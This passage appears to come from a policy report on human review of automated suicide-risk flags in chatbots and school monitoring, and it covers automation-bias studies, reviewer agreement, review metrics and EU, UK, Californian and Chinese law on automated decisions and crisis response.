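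Clinicians chose to assess the patient's risk in 121 of the 289 appointments with a pop-up (42%) and in 12 of the 307 with the passive display (4%). The model and the threshold were the same in both groups, so the difference comes from how the software presented the flag. If a company's human oversight consists of showing risk scores on a dashboard, its reviewers may assess risk in a similarly small share of flagged cases, close to 4%.

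The passive display may have led to fewer assessments than no alert at all. A year earlier, with no alerts, clinicians in these clinics had recorded a suicide risk assessment for 8% of patients with similar scores. The trial randomised appointments rather than clinicians, so the same doctor could get a pop-up for one patient and only the passive display for the next, and might have taken the missing pop-up as a sign that the patient was not at risk. This is speculation, and the two years may have differed in other ways.

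The 42% also counts decisions to assess, whether or not an assessment was recorded. Clinicians decided to assess in response to the pop-up in 121 appointments, but only 63 of those had an assessment in the notes.

The 58% of pop-ups that led to no assessment are harder to interpret. A doctor who closed the window may have known the patient well and judged the flag to be false, or may just have been running late. Clinicians left 40 comments, only four of which called the alert inappropriate for the patient. The trial can't show whether the dismissals were right, because the records contained no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group over the next 30 days. Walsh and colleagues did not design it to detect a difference in suicidal behaviour. It shows that a pop-up gets doctors to decide to ask about suicide risk, but not whether asking prevents suicidal behaviour. A randomised trial under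 way in three American health systems should provide more evidence on that question. According to *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*, it adds a risk model to clinicians' usual screening, which can otherwise end when a patient skips the questionnaire or denies suicidal thoughts.

The lack of any recorded attempts is odd in itself. The flagged patients' average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which, taken at face value, implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded because another hospital treated them, and some of the doctors' questions may have helped. But a gap of this size suggests that the model overestimated risk in these clinics. In that case a doctor who dismissed the pop-up was usually right, whatever the reason. (In an earlier test without alerts, Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports,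 one in 23 flagged people later reported suicidal thoughts.)

The trial also provides little evidence about alert fatigue, which Walsh and colleagues name as a drawback of pop-ups. The 289 pop-ups went to 71 clinicians, or about four each in six months. A reviewer at a chatbot company might see more flags than that in a morning.

### Obeying the machine

The experiment closest to decisions about users tested whether people would send medical help or the police. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. The researchers told participants to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. They varied his race and religion at random, and trained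 one version of an AI model to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men.

Without AI advice, participants showed no detectable bias. When clinicians saw the biased model's recommendations on what to do, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. The figures for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical experience gave little protection against the model's bias.

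Other participants saw only a note that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence, with no recommendation. In these groups, the biased model produced no detectable disparity. Its flag alone left clinicians' odds of calling the police about the same, while its recommendation to call them multiplied those odds by 2.8. That increase would take a clinician who would otherwise have called the police in 30% of cases to about 55%.

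The evidence on how closely clinicians followed the biased model is stronger than the evidence on racial disparity. The 95% intervals for how closely they followed it are far apart (1.81 to 4.40 for recommendations, 0.57 to 1.33 for flags), but the intervals for racial disparity overlap. A drawback of flags is that clinicians also followed the unbiased model less closely when it only flagged. Still, a review screen that shows which messages triggered the classifier is probably safer than one that recommends notifying the user's sister.

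Wrong suggestions can mislead experts even in their own specialty. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, participants were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it did not. Their confidence did not vary with whether the software was right, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor safeguard against its mistakes.

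Newer classifiers built on language models can explain a flag in fluent prose, which may make reviewers less likely to correct its mistakes. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language increases this bias, but none of the studies it reviewed had tested this directly.

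These experiments may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did something close to their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. A trained reviewer who believes a life may depend on the decision will presumably try harder than someone paid by the task. But the radiologists did badly even though they were experts reading mammograms, so a professional team is not necessarily immune.

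The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. Staff would therefore confirm more flags if a review tool let them confirm with one click but required a written reason for rejection, and fewer if the tool made rejection easier.

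### Tuning it out

People also distrust software that they have seen fail, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Unlike alert fatigue, it comes from a decision to distrust the tool rather than from exhaustion, though the two would look alike in a log of decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that most studies of automation bias involve diagnostic tasks, where there is a fact to find, while most studies of algorithm aversion involve forecasts of what people will do. If that pattern holds for suicide risk, reviewers will defer too much to a classifier that grades messages and too little to one that predicts deaths. The pattern is uncertain, however, because most of the studies in the 2025 survey that found automation bias involved forecasts.

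Base rates may matter more than the type of task. Dratsch's radiologists learned to trust the software from ten correct suggestions in a row. A reviewer at the imaginary service would get the opposite lesson, because about eleven of every twelve flags are false. Someone who rejected every flag there without reading it would be right 92% of the time and would help nobody. (This is also why a company can't judge its reviewers by the percentage of decisions they get right.)

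Fear of blame, by contrast, pushes reviewers to confirm flags. If a reviewer rejects a flag and the user dies, the company will find out who rejected it. If a reviewer confirms a mistaken flag and the user's friend gets a needless message, the reviewer will probably not be blamed. Whether reviewers reject too many flags or confirm too many may therefore depend on which mistakes managers punish. A company that counts only missed cases can expect its reviewers to confirm almost any flag.

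### How far clinicians agree about suicide risk

If two competent reviewers would decide the same case differently, the outcome for the user depends on which of them reviews it. *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment across health professionals* (Torino, Delvecchio and colleagues, 2026) summarises a recent experiment in which trained psychotherapists and psychology students rated the suicide risk in written cases. Agreement was low in both groups and lowest for "moderate" risk. Individual psychotherapists were also only moderately consistent in their own ratings.

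Suppose two reviewers each confirm half of the flags, and their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.4 (an invented figure). They will agree on 70% of cases, so for the other 30% of users the decision depends on which reviewer handles the case. Low agreement on moderate risk is a particular problem because reviewers are supposed to be most useful in cases that are neither clearly safe nor clearly severe.

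Structured instruments seem to help raters agree. In *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV*, raters in Dutch secure youth care used a structured tool to judge several kinds of risk in 30 cases. Their final judgements about suicide had an intraclass correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less on the total scores for the young people's vulnerabilities (0.46) and strengths (0.29), so they reached similar conclusions even though they read the evidence rather differently. In *Identifying subtypes of suicidality*, raters sorted 75 emergency psychiatry cases into four types, such as suicidality that arises from upheaval in a person's life. Agreement on these types, which do not measure how much danger a person is in, ranged from 0.83 to 0.96.

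Torino and colleagues plan to test whether structure is the cause. They will randomly assign members of ten groups, from psychiatrists to the general public, to judge written cases either with the Columbia scale and about five minutes of training or by their own impressions. People who use the scale will choose among three categories, while the others will pick a number from 1 to 9. This difference could make the results harder to interpret, because it is easier to agree when there are fewer options.

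High agreement between reviewers does not prove that they are accurate, either, because two reviewers who always defer to the classifier will always agree with each other. A company has to hide the classifier's output from both reviewers for its agreement figures to be informative.

### Review at school monitoring companies

Many companies that monitor pupils do not claim to have human reviewers. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 such companies between February and June 2024. All 14 reported some form of automated flagging, and six reported a secondary human review team. ManagedMethods, which the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, chose to replace Gaggle, was one of the eight that did not report a review team.

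The survey also lists Gaggle as having no review team, but Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) promises that trained safety professionals review every potential concern before it goes to a district. O'Daffer and colleagues acknowledge that websites are often marketing tools and may not reflect what companies do in practice. Gaggle has an interest in describing its review favourably, but it seems unlikely to have invented a review operation that its customers could ask about. Most likely, its website didn't make the review clear in early 2024.

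Gaggle's figures for the 2024–25 school year, which are a vendor's claim, describe a very large filter:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Items of pupils' content that software analysed | nearly 6.9 billion |
| Items that people reviewed | more than 8.7 million |
| Incidents that Gaggle passed to districts | 482,203 |
| Incidents serious enough for an emergency phone call | 26,855 |

If each incident came from one item, Gaggle's reviewers passed on about one in 18 of the items they saw. This suggests that they don't simply approve whatever the classifier flags, but it doesn't show that they chose well. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for Trusted Contact. If almost two-thirds of Gaggle's incidents were non-issues, as in Lawrence, about 160,000 were real, and review raised the share of items worth a school's time from one in 54 to about one in three. But the published figures would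 be the same if the reviewers had also dismissed another 160,000 real incidents. The totals cover drugs, guns and other concerns as well as suicide, so they can't show how well the reviewers recognise pupils at risk of suicide.

### Green's objection and a child-welfare hotline

Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and he argues that requiring this oversight can itself do harm. The policies assume that people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, but the evidence suggests that most can't. In his view, the requirement then makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. An agency that would never let the tool decide alone can buy it because an employee signs off on the decisions. When someone gets hurt, the vendor and the agency can blame that employee.

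He would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification democratically before the agency could adopt the tool.

Green was writing about governments, but his argument also applies readily to companies. A company whose suicide classifier is wrong eleven times in twelve could defend alerting users' relatives by saying that a person checks every case. If that person confirms 99% of the classifier's flags, the defence is worthless, and outsiders have no way of knowing the confirmation rate. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that he has made a similar point about banned Gmail accounts. The overseers have many cases and little time, and people may not be good at judging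 such bans anyway.

The best evidence against Green's argument is an earlier study by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, and they needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case the software labelled a "mandatory" investigation. The county later discovered that a glitch had fed the model wrong inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

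The workers did not always follow the software. They investigated 66% of all the cases it labelled mandatory, but 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. They seem to have been right to investigate the underscored cases more often. When social workers visited families in that range, they opened a case more than half the time if the displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the time otherwise.

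This is evidence, from trained staff making real decisions, that people can oversee algorithms. But it gives weaker support for having people confirm suicide flags, because those reviewers mainly have to catch inflated scores, and the workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Below the top band, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases with correct ones. Even when a case was mistakenly labelled "mandatory", they investigated it more often than not. A reviewer who sees only flagged conversations also can't find danger that the software underrated, which is what these workers did best.

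De-Arteaga and colleagues also attribute the workers' success to conditions that many review teams could not match. The workers had heard the call, could open the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Many of the errors were in data they could look up themselves. Green's demand for evidence before adoption still holds, because oversight at the hotline worked under good conditions, and each institution would still have to prove that its own conditions are good.

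*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need the power to change the outcome (causal power), enough information about the case and the system (epistemic access), self-control, and intentions that fit the job. The hotline workers met all four reasonably well, although needing the supervisor's approval limited their power somewhat.

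### Thin context, little time and constant distress

Most reviewers of suicide flags have less information than the hotline workers. They may see only an excerpt or a summary written by another model, and even a full transcript may tell them little that the classifier missed. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* describes a similar problem with a depression chatbot. People and the software agreed on 97% of the suicide risk factors in simulated conversations. That is reassuring about the software, but it also means a human monitor could have corrected it on at most 3% of them. The chatbot's developers say it is not clear whether human monitoring of the conversations is efficient and effective.

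Time pressure and task complexity both make automation bias worse, according to studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. If Gaggle's reviewers spent one minute on each of their 8.7 million items, they would need about 145,000 hours, or some 90 people working full-time through a 40-week school year. At ten seconds an item, 15 people could do it, but ten seconds is hardly enough to read an essay. A company can meet a target such as OpenAI's one hour by hiring more reviewers or by having the same ones read less, and users can't tell which it has done.

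The work can also wear reviewers down. The closest comparison is with crisis counsellors, whom *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) describes as juggling several text conversations at once while managing suicide risk, under conditions that lead to burnout and turnover. Unlike counsellors, reviewers who may only confirm or reject a flag cannot reply to the desperate messages they read, and they may never learn what happened to the senders. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) warns that poor working conditions can reduce overseers' motivation and attention. Some reviewers may protect themselves by reading less closely, which would look like alert fatigue even when the number of alerts was modest.

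Turnover may also weaken review, because a team that replaces its staff every year may soon consist entirely of people who have never judged a case without seeing a machine's opinion. The hotline workers could challenge the score partly because they had learned to work without it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether later recruits would do as well. The counsellors in the 2026 study, who used an AI assistant, reported less mental strain and greater efficiency but worried about losing their skills and relying on it too much.

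### What a platform would have to measure

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from researchers in several disciplines, counts oversight as effective only if it reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is, including harm from the human intervention itself. For suicide flags, that condition can be written down. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of true and false flags. As before, $B$ is the average benefit of acting on a true flag and $H$ the harm of acting on a false one. Let $\delta$ be the share of the benefit that a person loses because help waits for a reviewer. Leaving aside the reviewers' wages, review is better than acting on every flag automatically if

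$$F(1-b)H > T\left[(1-a) + a\delta\right]B$$

The left side is the harm that reviewers prevent by rejecting false flags. The right side is the benefit lost when they reject true flags and delay help for people whose true flags they confirm. For the review team that confirmed 90% of true flags and 10% of false ones, review is worthwhile if $B$ is less than about 100 times $H$, assuming delay does no harm. If waiting reduces the benefit by 5%, the limit falls to about 69 times $H$. Review by such a team would easily be worthwhile for police visits, because a needless visit does so much harm, but probably not for helpline banners, because a needless banner does so little.

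Reviewers should also have to do better than a stricter threshold, which the company can set for free. Raising the hypothetical classifier's threshold left 600 true flags and 999 false ones. The same review team also let through 999 false flags but kept 810 true ones, so it kept flags on 210 more people in danger. If it had confirmed only two-thirds of the true flags, its results would have matched those of the stricter threshold.

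To estimate $a$ and $b$, the company needs to know which flags were true, or at least what careful clinicians would say about them. It could give a random sample of flags, both confirmed and rejected, to clinicians who see neither the classifier's score nor the first reviewer's decision. The sample of rejected flags has to be large because few of them are true. In the example, 90 of the 9,081 rejected flags were true, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. Chance alone could make that five or 18, so the company could conclude only that $a$ was between about 83% and 95%. That is precise enough to distinguish a careful team from a careless one, but not to rank individual reviewers.

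A company can test for automation bias more directly by giving reviewers the same conversations with and without the classifier's verdict. If they find a suicide risk in many more conversations when they see the verdict, they are following it. A simple remedy may be to have reviewers decide before they see the verdict. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment, trainee teachers who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice were less easily misled by it. Nobody appears to have tried this with suicide flags, and it would make each review slower.

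To test for alert fatigue, the company could add conversations that clinicians have already judged dangerous to the queue and record how many the reviewers reject, comparing the start of a shift with the end and a quiet week with a busy one. It should also time the decisions and report the slowest as well as the average, because a team that usually takes 20 minutes but sometimes takes nine hours will be slowest on the night when the most people are in danger.

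## What the law requires

California, New York and China require some chatbot companies to detect when a user is in danger and respond, though the American laws barely mention human reviewers. The European Union and the United Kingdom limit what an organisation may decide about a person by software alone. Those limits also apply to decisions about loans and job applications, and the laws that set them contain no general duty to look for suicidal users.

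### Article 22 and health data

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal effects for them or affect them about as seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

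A police visit or the loss of an account that someone relied on would almost certainly be serious enough, but a helpline banner would not. An alert to a parent is a less clear case, though a court would probably include it if it considered what the parent might do next.

The terms are stricter for health data. An organisation then needs the person's explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest, together with suitable safeguards. A contract is not enough, so a chatbot company can't authorise automatic bans of suicidal users in its ordinary terms of service. (The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to widen the contract exception, which would make little difference here for the same reason.)

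A suicide flag almost certainly counts as health data, since the GDPR's definition includes mental health. In the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case, the EU's Court of Justice treated orders for medicines from an online pharmacy as health data even though a customer might have been buying for somebody else. By that reasoning, a flag is still health data even if it may be wrong. Scanning everyone's messages for such data also needs its own legal ground. Facebook kept its suicide detection out of the EU.

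The GDPR lets an organisation use health data to protect someone's life if that person is physically or legally unable to consent, but it has no such exception for automated decisions that use health data. If a user writes that she has taken an overdose and then stops replying, an employee who reads the chat can call an ambulance, but software could make that call alone only if she had already given explicit consent or a specific law allowed it.

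### When a score is already a decision

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by putting an employee between the classifier and the action. The Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it merely supplied scores and that the bank made the decisions.

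The court rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges worried about a gap in protection, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

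School monitoring fits this pattern. Suppose a vendor scores a pupil's messages and a counsellor decides whether to call the parents. If counsellors call after nearly every high score, the vendor has arguably already made the decision, and Article 22 applies to the vendor. The ruling concerned contracts, so a court would have to extend it to alerts and police visits. It probably would, because the gap that worried the judges also exists in those cases.

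At a chatbot company, the classifier and the reviewer usually belong to the same organisation, so there is no third party. The issue is then whether the reviewer is really involved in the decision. Guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 requires the review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

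A review team that confirms 99% of flags would find it very hard to show that it decides anything. But the court set no percentage, and a confirmation rate alone could mislead a judge. In the earlier hypothetical, the careful team rejected about 83% of flags, and the team that hardly looked rejected 80%. A company would have a better defence if it had tested its reviewers on the same conversations with and without the classifier's verdict.

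When people review only flagged cases, they leave the unflagged ones to the software. This usually breaches nobody's rights, because unflagged users keep the service they already had. It would be different if a hospital offered treatment only to patients who scored above a cut-off, because an automated decision would deny treatment to everyone below it, however carefully clinicians examined those above.

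Where Article 22 applies, people can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that the organisation must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. A flagged user could therefore ask which of her messages contributed to the flag and how, and a company whose classifier outputs only a category may struggle to answer.

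### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended to evaluate emergency calls, to dispatch or prioritize police, fire or ambulance crews, or to triage patients in emergency care. The list would cover software that ranked calls to an ambulance service by suicide risk, as well as a model that an emergency department used to decide whom to see first.

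A classifier that only triggers a banner is not on the Act's list. It is less clear whether the list covers a classifier that a chatbot company uses to report users to the police. The classifier evaluates chats, not emergency calls, and a dispatcher decides whether to send anyone. The Act's test is a system's intended purpose, so the company could argue that its tool has nothing to do with dispatch. That argument would fail if the company had arranged for high scores to go straight into a police queue.

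The Act exempts some listed systems from high-risk status if they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. Scoring someone's suicide risk is profiling, so a provider could not use that exemption. A hospital model can also be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, so they don't apply to a classifier that analyses only text. They might apply to a tool that infers distress from a pupil's voice, and the Act bans emotion recognition in schools except for medical or safety reasons.

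Article 14 requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 requires human confirmation of an output before action only for remote biometric identification, generally by two people. An ambulance service could therefore comply by letting software rank calls while a trained supervisor watched and occasionally intervened. Ben Green's objection also applies to Article 14, which requires conditions in which overseers could catch errors but does not require anyone to measure how many they catch.

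The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether Article 14 binds anyone in December 2026 depends on the outcome of that proposal. The date matters little for most chat classifiers because they are probably not high-risk.

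### Complaints, and the United Kingdom's changes

The Digital Services Act requires human oversight after a platform has acted, when a user complains. If an online platform removes a post or suspends an account for breaking its rules, Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not make it by automated means alone. The Act also requires the platform to give its reasons for the removal or suspension and to disclose whether software made that decision.

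A complaint lets the user explain what the transcript leaves out. But someone in a suicidal crisis may not be able to write one, and Article 20 helps only users who complain. It also covers only services that disseminate users' content to the public, so it applies to Instagram but probably not to a private conversation with a chatbot.

The same Act requires hosting companies to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. Attempting suicide is not a crime in EU countries, so this creates no duty to report a suicidal user.

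The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new version, in force since February 2026, lets organisations make significant decisions by software alone in many more cases. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Most of the old restriction still applies to decisions that use health data. A decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far the decision was based on profiling when they judge whether the involvement was meaningful.

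The 2025 Act also made it easier for organisations to use personal data to safeguard children and vulnerable adults, because they no longer have to weigh the person's interests against their own in each case. An organisation that relies on this provision may not make a significant decision by software alone.

### Duties to detect and respond

The American and Chinese rules start from the user's danger. This table compares them, along with a Californian bill that shows what a legal requirement for human review might look like:

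| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Required response | Must a person review? | Notice to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Crisis referral | No | No |
| New York, companion law | In force | The same | Crisis referral | No | No |
| California, Adam's Law | Signed in September 2026 | Credible and imminent threat by a child | Referral and further action | Apparently not | To a parent, in certain cases |
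| California, AB 1988 | Apparently not passed | Two credible crisis expressions in 72 hours | Pause in the chat | Yes, before the chat resumes | Under the company's own policy |
| China, human-like AI rules | In force | Clear signs of a life-threatening state | Intervention | No | To a guardian or emergency contact |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from running a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol to prevent suicidal content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and companies must publish details of it. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not bots used only for purposes like customer service or technical assistance. The law could well cover ChatGPT, since people use it for more than work.

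The duty depends on what a user expresses, so it doesn't require anyone to predict a death. The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that it gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. The Columbia scale is an obvious candidate, but the evidence for it comes mainly from clinicians and others asking people its questions, which is a different task from classifying unprompted messages.

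SB 243 requires the same referral for a vague wish to be dead and for a plan to act tonight, so a company could probably comply with a well-tested yes-or-no detector. Krishnan and colleagues argue that the law is turning the distinction between passive distress and active planning into a compliance requirement, but the statute doesn't go that far. The word "measuring" in the statute might imply grades of severity, though a court would have to read that meaning into it.

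From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, along with their protocols. They don't have to report how many referrals were mistaken or how many users the detector missed. If each flag produced one referral, the imaginary service with a million users would report 10,890 referrals at its original threshold and 1,599 at the stricter one, even with the same users in the same danger. Differences between companies' totals would therefore mostly reflect differences in their thresholds.

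People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Companies have a legal reason to set the threshold low, because failing to give a referral can break the law but giving a needless one can't. A low threshold is sensible for showing a banner, but it would be harmful if it also triggered something worse for the user.

Published protocols show how little a company needs to disclose. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) covers Pi, a chatbot for adults. When the company's systems detect suicidal content, Pi acknowledges the user's distress and directs them to local crisis services through ThroughLine, the directory that Claude's banner also uses. Pi may also pause the conversation. The protocol does not give a threshold, error rate or measurement method, and it does not mention human review or contact with anyone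 else.

New York's law is similar but shorter. It requires a companion chatbot to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The law took effect on 5 November 2025, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

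### Adam's Law

California went further for children in SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that companies will have to notify parents in certain cases if a child threatens self-harm, and that OpenAI publicly supported the bill. The law is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI.

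The details of that duty changed as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier analysis for the California Legislature describes a notice within 12 hours of signs that a child faced a "substantial risk" of harm, if the child's account was linked to a parent's. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* summarises the signed version as requiring certain actions after a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. Under the second wording, a company would send fewer alerts, and fewer of them should be false. The summary mentions no human reviewer, so a company could apparently use a classifier to decide whether a threat was credible and imminent.

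*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that every company the law covers must either determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. The bill author's California State Senate page describes age checks based on an age-bracket signal that another state law requires. This signal could make companies less dependent on classifiers that guess a user's age.

Under Adam's Law, a child can sue if a faulty crisis protocol causes actual harm. According to Mondaq's *California Opens the Courthouse Door*, financial harm must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", which the law leaves undefined. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child would find it hard to sue over a mistaken alert that followed the protocol, even if a parent reacted violently,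 because the company would have done what the law required. Like SB 243, the law therefore mainly penalises failures to act.

California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so companies probably did not yet have to comply in December 2026.

### A bill that would have required a reviewer

AB 1988, another Californian bill, is the clearest attempt to require human review in this area of law. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the version of 14 April 2026. The chatbot would give the user crisis contacts and a warning after a first "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that in context reasonably indicates intent or desire to harm oneself or others. If the user made a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying. The company could not end the pause until a human moderator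 had reviewed the statement in context, chosen a course of action and documented the reasons.

The software would impose the restriction alone, and a person would be needed only to lift it. In OpenAI's Trusted Contact, a person reviews the case before a message goes to a friend, so a slow review delays the message. Under AB 1988, a slow review would extend the time the chatbot does not respond. The board's analysis mentions no time limit for the review.

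The bill's original version set a fixed pause of 20 minutes, with no reviewer. To justify the pause, its findings cite research on crisis counselling as showing that interrupting rumination can reduce emotional intensity and impulsivity. That research supports a short break much better than one whose length depends on staffing, and a brief automatic pause might well be kinder.

The amended bill, AB 1988, would have required companies to publish a policy on suspending accounts and notifying "appropriate contacts or authorities", but it did not specify when they should do either. CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026) lists the bill as reaching the Senate on 21 May 2026, and it does not appear to have become law.

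Illinois requires professional approval, but only within therapy. A 2025 law bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions and from using it to produce treatment plans they have not reviewed and approved. It also bars them from using AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states, so checking a suicide classifier's flags would not be enough to allow a therapist there to use one.

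No federal act appears to require chatbot companies to detect suicide risk, have a person review flags or notify anyone. The Stored Communications Act permits a provider of communication services to give the contents of messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires the disclosure. Lawyers could dispute whether a chatbot company is such a provider, and whether a classifier's output that nobody at the company has read amounts to a good-faith belief.

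### China drops the human takeover

China's rules cover services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. They took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). They exclude work assistants, question-answering tools and customer service that involve no such interaction. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) says the rules probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

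The December 2025 draft, reproduced by the Chinese news site Huanqiu, had the strictest requirement for human involvement of any of these rules. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, it would have required a person to take over the conversation and the company to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The final version omits the takeover requirement. Under Article 13, in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, a company that finds a user in extreme emotional distress must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows a life-threatening state, such as carrying out a suicide, the company must intervene with appropriate help and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

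Requiring a person to take over the conversation would have been expensive. It would also have gone well beyond review, because the person would have had to talk to the user, which OpenAI's reviewers do not appear to do. The regulators removed this requirement but kept the duty to contact someone, so a company can comply with software alone.

Lawyers differ slightly on how strict the remaining duty is. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) says that companies must contact someone "when necessary". Latham & Watkins describe the contact as mandatory, and Article 13 supports their reading because it contains no such qualification.

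The final rules also require companies to collect a guardian's or emergency contact's details from users in general. The draft had required this at registration only for minors and elderly people. A Chinese user may still be able to choose whom the company contacts, as in Trusted Contact, but can't opt out and keep the service, so choosing a contact is much weaker evidence of consent.

Another change protects users from losing the service. The draft required companies that found a "major safety hazard" in a user to restrict, suspend or end that user's access and report to the authorities. This could have applied to a suicidal person. The final Article 24 covers serious risks in the service itself and no longer requires companies to report.

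The fines are small, reaching 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm, though regulators can also order a company to stop the service. Separately, China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse decisions that are made by software alone and significantly affect their rights. It is unclear how someone could use that right after an alert has already gone to a family member.

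Partnership on AI has warned that companies face mandates in different jurisdictions that may contradict each other or lack evidence. For example, an automatic message to an emergency contact could satisfy Article 13 in China but, without explicit consent or a suitable law, breach Article 22 in the EU. To use one system in both places, a company would need reviewers who act fast enough to count as "prompt" in China and independently enough to count as human involvement in the EU.

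### A banner, a suspension and a call to the police

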